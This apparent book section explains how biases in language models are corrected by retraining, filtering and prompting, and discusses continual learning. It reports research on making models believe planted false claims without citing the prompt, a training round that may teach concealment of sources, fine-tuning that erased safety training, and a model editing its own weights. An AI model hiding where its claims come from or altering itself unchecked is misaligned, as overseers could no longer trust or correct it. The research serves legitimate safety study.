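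These results come from one training run per condition and simple two-option questions, and the models had no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The good examples also lowered average scores on seven general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence from similar experiments that added documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. In some, the effects lasted through reinforcement learning, while in others they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) argues for adding such data from the start, because later training can erode values that a model learns late.

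### Proxies and the Amazon recruiting tool

Deleting gender from the data before retraining may not prevent discrimination, because other information can act as a proxy, revealing gender indirectly.

The best-known example is a recruiting tool that a team at Amazon started building in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Reuters). According to the ACLU's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, the tool marked down graduates of certain women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's". Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* says the company made the tool treat such terms as neutral, but gave up by early 2017 because it couldn't ensure that the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The bias may not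 have been the only reason, because the tool also returned results almost at random, according to Arab News' 2018 copy of the Reuters story.

Suppose a company received equal numbers of résumés from equally qualified men and women, and hired 60 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. A certain word appears in 20 per cent of the women's résumés and 1 per cent of the men's. The company deletes gender from the data and trains a new model to predict its past decisions. The model can still use the word as a proxy for gender. About 95 per cent of the résumés with the word came from women, so the best prediction for them is a 31 per cent chance of being hired, compared with 47 per cent for résumés without it. If the company deleted the word too, the model could still use the next best proxy.

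The bias survives because the hiring decisions are still in the data. If the company corrected the decisions so that equally qualified men and women were hired at the same rate, the word would no longer help predict the decisions. But to do this, the company would have to judge fairly which rejected applicants deserved the job.

Recent studies have found many such clues in anonymised résumés. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues tested 18 language models on 4,000 versions of 100 résumés for Singapore, varying details that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders. These details could affect hiring outcomes. The languages a candidate spoke were enough to infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped reveal gender. Asking a model to explain its choice sometimes made the bias worse. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender could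 still be inferred from German résumés written by language models, even after researchers had anonymised them and made the wording gender-neutral.

The way researchers test for hiring bias can also make a model appear biased. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 comparisons of paired résumés. When a model had to choose one résumé from each pair, one group's selection rate was 0.39 times the other's, but the paper attributes this to the format and the order of the options, not to real bias. All three studies tested existing models or the résumés themselves, so they show that proxies remain available after anonymisation, but not how much a model retrained on anonymised data would rely on them.

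Retraining can also recreate a shortcut if nothing in the new data contradicts it. This happened when Busch and colleagues trained a network on all their compatible tasks together.

### Useful knowledge that filters remove

A filter broad enough to catch most of a bias will probably remove harmless text too. O'Brien and colleagues' word list flagged 9.36 per cent of the documents in the last stage of pretraining. Adding the small language model as a second check cleared nearly half of those, reducing the share removed to 4.96 per cent. They found no damage on general tests even with the stricter filter, but such tests could easily miss a loss in a narrow subject.

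How much filtering harms a model may depend on the model's size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares raw web text with filtered versions that kept between 2.1 and 50.4 per cent of it. These filters select for quality, not for lack of bias. A model with 15 million parameters did better on several of the filtered datasets than on the raw text, but a model with a billion parameters trained on the raw text had the lowest loss overall. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that filtered models improve more slowly on the removed subject as training compute increases. This is useful if the developer wants to suppress the whole subject, but harmful if they want to remove only a bias within it.

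Some biased text may even help a model learn to avoid the bias. O'Brien and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models pretrained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour after safety training. The explanation proposed in those studies is that a model needs to learn what harmful behaviour looks like to avoid it. Many of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour likewise describe an AI system that considers a misaligned action and rejects it. A developer could test this for a stereotype about nurses by retraining one model without the stereotyped passages and another with the same passages followed by a correction.

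## Correcting a model whose weights stay fixed

Only people who can change a model's weights can retrain or fine-tune it. Everyone else has to put the correction in the prompt. The model computes its answer from both its weights and the prompt, so changing the prompt can change the answer while the weights stay fixed.

### How text in the prompt changes an answer

If a prompt says that all the nurses in a certain hospital are men, the model's attention layers combine that statement with the word "nurse" when it appears later in the text. This changes the model's activations and therefore the probabilities of "he" and "she". The effect lasts only while the statement stays in the input. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

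The one-weight model gives a rough idea of when a prompt can correct a bias. Its weight stays at 2.20, which gives outcome A a probability of 90 per cent, and the prompt adds its own number to the log-odds. A prompt that adds −3 lowers the probability to 31 per cent. If the model had started at 99.9 per cent, the same prompt would lower it only to 98 per cent. Real networks don't simply add the two numbers, but the example shows how a prompt could correct a mild bias and hardly affect a strong one. The size of a prompt's effect also depends on training, because the weights determine how the model responds to any text.

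Contrary data can enter the prompt in several forms:

- An instruction states a rule, such as not to guess a nurse's sex. A company that builds a product on a model often puts its instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the user's text.
- Examples show the model some questions with good answers. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and a prompt without examples zero-shot.
- Retrieved documents come from a search that software runs outside the model. The software adds the results to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.
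- Stored notes are the facts or summaries that some products save from earlier conversations.

Retrieval suits facts that someone can look up, and it can beat training for exact figures. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported on Synapse, a Georgia Institute of Technology method that fine-tunes a model on machine-written news stories and questions about invented events. Synapse raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on questions about those events to 73.7 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent for one of the best alternatives. But the fine-tuned models sometimes got exact numbers wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and an ordinary database search did better on these.

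Retrieval helps less when the bias is a habit. A request for a story about a hospital would not normally trigger a search for statistics on male nurses. A stored note would already be available, but the model may then use it too often. *When Memories Get Good* reports that some models bring up notes where they don't belong, and that newer models do this less, although Kimi K2.5 still has the problem. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained on thousands of documents about one claim had a similar fault.

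### When the prompt contradicts the weights

*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on such conflicts. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would treat any claim in its prompt as something it already knew. Safety researchers sometimes need a model to believe something false during a test, and without such a model they would have to fine-tune a new one for every claim.

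They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write about 10,000 false claims in roughly the same four groups as Slocum and colleagues, from blatant falsehoods to claims about events after the model's training data ends. They put one claim at a time in the system prompt, inside a tag labelled "facts", and asked questions that depended on it. For example, for the claim that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, they asked which national capital in North America has the highest altitude.

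An answer counted towards the belief rate only if it followed the claim and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning cited the prompt as the source. By this measure, Qwen3-8B scored close to zero on all three kinds of indirect question before any special training. When its answer followed a claim, its output almost always cited the prompt as the source.

Sutradhar and Roger also report how often the model followed a claim at all. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false claims, putting each document's claim in the tag before it, and then tested the model on 80 new claims.

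| Documents per training claim | Followed a new claim | Followed it without citing the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 8% |
| 1 | 44% | 21% |
| 100 | 56% | 28% |
| 500 | 57% | 32% |

The untrained model followed the prompt in fewer than a third of its answers. A real correction would probably be followed more often, because these claims were false and appeared in an unexplained tag, with no argument or source. In some realistic scenarios, where the prompt described the model's own situation, small models without special training often acted on an ordinary system prompt.

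Training on more claims helped much more than writing more documents about each one. On simple questions about new claims, the belief rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made the test easier. Scores on claims from two public datasets were lower. Still, the result suggests that how much a model relies on its prompt is a learned tendency that a developer can change.

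Sutradhar and Roger also found most blatant falsehoods hard to instil, as Slocum and colleagues had with fine-tuning. More surprisingly, belief rates were also low for events after the end of the training data, though nothing in the weights contradicted them. The model had no other source for these events, so it tended to cite the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger counted this as a failure, but someone correcting an error would usually be happy with an answer that follows the correction and names its source.

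The researchers then told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the claims. The specially trained model maintained the claims more often than the original model, but less often than models fine-tuned on a single claim. Slocum and colleagues had likewise found that models mostly abandoned claims planted by a prompt when challenged. A true correction should hold up better, but a user who insists on the myth might still persuade the model to abandon the correction.

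Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of disbelief inside the network with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained no claim. In the specially trained model, they appeared about as rarely with a false claim as with a true one. This is some evidence that the training did more than make the model's answers agree with the claim. A later round of reinforcement learning is harder to interpret, because it rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt and may only have taught it not to say where the claim came from.

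The models in the study had 7 to 27 billion parameters. Sutradhar and Roger think more capable models may be harder to convince because they have stronger prior knowledge and are more likely to detect a conflict.

Sometimes the correct answer is already in the weights, and a prompt only has to elicit it. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, the models that gave outdated facts had also learned the newer ones, and a time cue in the prompt was enough to make them give those instead.

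### Social bias after prompting

A prompt has a less definite target when it corrects a social bias than when it corrects a false claim. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the biases a model shows without a task prompt remain when it is given one. The paper used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In "The surgeon called the nurse and told her about a new patient", grammar determines that "her" means the nurse. In other sentences, the pronoun could refer to either person.

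For each occupation, they measured

bias = share of times chosen with a male pronoun − share of times chosen with a female pronoun

If a model takes "he" to mean the surgeon 80 per cent of the time and "she" to mean the surgeon 30 per cent of the time, its bias for that occupation is 50 points. The study averaged the absolute value of this difference over 40 occupations. It also calculated the correlation, across occupations, between the model's bias in plain text prediction and its bias in multiple-choice answers.

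The correlation was at least 0.94 in the four main models, all fine-tuned to follow instructions, and at least 0.96 in two base models. On questions about other groups, it was at least 0.98 for age, 0.99 for socioeconomic status and 0.79 for physical appearance, but the lower limits were only 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference to the gender result.

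These figures show that the pattern of bias survives, but they don't measure the size of the bias. If a prompt halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. Llama 3 70B roughly fits this example. With a simple question and no examples, its average bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points, while the correlation was still 0.94. In Llama 3 8B, the average bias fell only from 36.9 to 27.8 points.

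The bias was also much larger when the sentence left the answer open. With a simple question, Llama 3 8B's bias was 48.7 points on ambiguous sentences and 7.3 on the others, while the larger Llama's was 17.1 and 2.7. So the models mostly followed the text when it gave the answer and relied on the stereotype when it didn't. A request for a story about a nurse also leaves the pronoun open.

Adding 100 examples that went against the stereotypes reduced Llama 3 8B's average bias from 27.8 to 20.6 points, but also lowered its accuracy on unambiguous sentences from 94.9 to 90.5 per cent. Choosing more examples about the occupations with the worst bias lowered the average bias to 15.1 points. This often reversed the bias on unambiguous sentences, even for strongly stereotyped jobs such as carpenter, but only reduced it on ambiguous ones.

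Sivakumar and colleagues also tried prompts designed to remove bias. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Prompting method | Accuracy | Average bias | Correlation with the original bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 94.9% | 27.8 points | 0.98 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 94.2% | 25.8 points | 0.96 |
| Asking the model to answer again without bias | 93.6% | 29.6 points | 0.97 |
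| Neutral placeholders, then the original words | 90.3% | 5.7 points | 0.69 |
| Reversed stereotypes, stated with "all" | 87.9% | 18.1 points | −0.62 |
| Reversed stereotypes, stated with "most" | 96.0% | 9.3 points | −0.47 |

The plain instruction had very little effect, and asking again slightly increased the bias. Replacing words with neutral placeholders and then restoring the originals cut the bias by about four fifths.

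The reversed stereotypes were sentences such as "all flutists are men, and all drummers are women", which worked by adding a skew in the opposite direction. The version with "all" overcorrected, making the model less accurate on sentences that matched the usual stereotype than on those that didn't. The version with "most" made accuracy on the two kinds of sentence nearly equal. Irrelevant sentences such as "all people are alive" had no such effect, so the content of the added text mattered.

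No method worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. With placeholders, the correlation was still 0.88 in Llama 3 70B, 0.93 in Falcon 40B and 0.95 in Mistral 7B. Reversed stereotypes with "all" produced a negative correlation in both Llama models and Mistral but left Falcon's at 0.87. A developer would therefore have to test a debiasing prompt for each use, and again whenever the model changes.

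Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that debiasing prompts work better in models that reason better. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from four models, and the strongest of them responded less to the placeholders than the smaller Llama did. The paper also acknowledges that its correlations do not prove that the bias in plain text prediction causes the bias in the prompted answers. Developers have since replaced all four models, and a 2026 model may follow a fairness instruction much more reliably.

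### Why developers keep the weights fixed

One reason a deployed model doesn't learn from its users' corrections is that its developer tested a particular set of weights, and the results may no longer apply if those weights change. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning models assume a single base model that doesn't change. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, says people trust a model partly because they expect what worked yesterday to work today. A model that kept learning might behave differently for different users, which he says would cause security and consistency problems.

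Developers also freeze a model's weights because some users would teach it the wrong things. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, if a model updated every time it got feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget some of its original training. This is a realistic worry, since ten examples wiped out a Llama model's safety training in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. With frozen weights, one user's data can't change another user's answers unless the developer later trains on it.

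Fixed weights keep a bias in place for every user, but they also let the developer measure and study it, correct it in a new version and compare the two versions before releasing one. The model's behaviour can still vary between users because their stored notes and retrieved documents differ. A developer who tests only the model alone may miss a bias that appears when the product adds a user's notes.

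A compromise is to keep the shared weights fixed and give each customer a separate LoRA correction. Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way, and each correction takes no more memory than a short phone video, according to Transformer. Separate corrections would confine a bad update to the customer who made it, but that customer would still have to check for forgetting and for bias that returns on unfamiliar prompts.

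The start-up Noeri, in a passage that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes in his newsletter, argues for learning during use because a developer can't foresee every error and the world keeps changing after a model's release. Goodhart also sees a benefit in models that learn with a particular person, if their developers deploy them carefully. With such models, a correction to a bias would still apply the next day, without anyone having to repeat it.

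In an interview with the researcher Ilya Sutskever, the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel said that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. This is a good argument for correcting models after release, but it doesn't require a model's weights to change during a conversation, because engineers fix aeroplanes and Linux in versions that they can test first.

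### How serious is the limit?

Patel (2025) called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to edit transcripts and choose clips, and found that the models did a mediocre job and didn't improve with feedback as his human editors did. He compared prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and writing better instructions for the next. A model could pick up his preferences during a session but lost them when it ended, and summaries of the session left out too much. For example, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, would sometimes undo an improvement because the summary hadn't recorded the reason for it.

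Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that he was right to stress continual learning. Sutskever argued that people know far less than a pretrained model and rely on learning as they go. He imagines a superintelligent system as something like a very able 15-year-old who would learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job.

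Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the limit matters less. In February 2026, he told Patel that learning from the prompt resembles a person's learning on the job, though it is "a little weaker and a little short term". A prompt of a million tokens holds what a person might need days or weeks to read. A coding model can read a company's whole codebase at the start of a task, while a new employee might take six months to get to know it. He thought broad training and long prompts might be enough for most of the economic effects he expects, and that continual learning itself had a good chance of being solved within one or two years.

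Patel replied that programming is unusual because much of what a worker needs is already written down in the code. He also said that people notice models getting worse when prompts get very long. Amodei attributed the decline to how developers train and run the models, and called it an engineering problem.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt took a middle position in a reply to Patel's essay. He argued that current training methods could work much as human learning does, but that models learn less from each attempt and are worse at judging their own work. He thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast tasks.

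The dispute is mostly about skills and preferences that a model lacks, but a bias is something the model has already learned. A note in the prompt about how an editor likes his clips adds missing information, while a note correcting a stereotype about nurses has to counteract what is already in the weights. Amodei could be right that long prompts are enough for most jobs, even if they are a poor way to correct a bias. The updates Patel wants would still cause the forgetting, relapses and narrow corrections that other kinds of training produce.

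Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way", according to Transformer. He gave no test for "satisfying", but a reasonable one would be whether a released model keeps learning from its work without losing what it had already learned.

The research published by late November 2026 falls short of that. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), Fan and colleagues let a model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights without any training. In eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't build up. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Fan and colleagues also call for a person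 to approve each altered model.

Synapse updates a model's knowledge of events, but its developers haven't tested it as a system for following real news. Goodhart thinks Google's Nested Learning, which lets parts of a network change at different speeds, doesn't solve forgetting either. None of these is a product that learns from its users, so they don't confirm Douglas's forecast, though a laboratory could have made more progress than it has published.

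They fit better with Patel's prediction from December 2025. He expected laboratories to release a real advance in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but he thought human-level learning was perhaps another five to ten years away.
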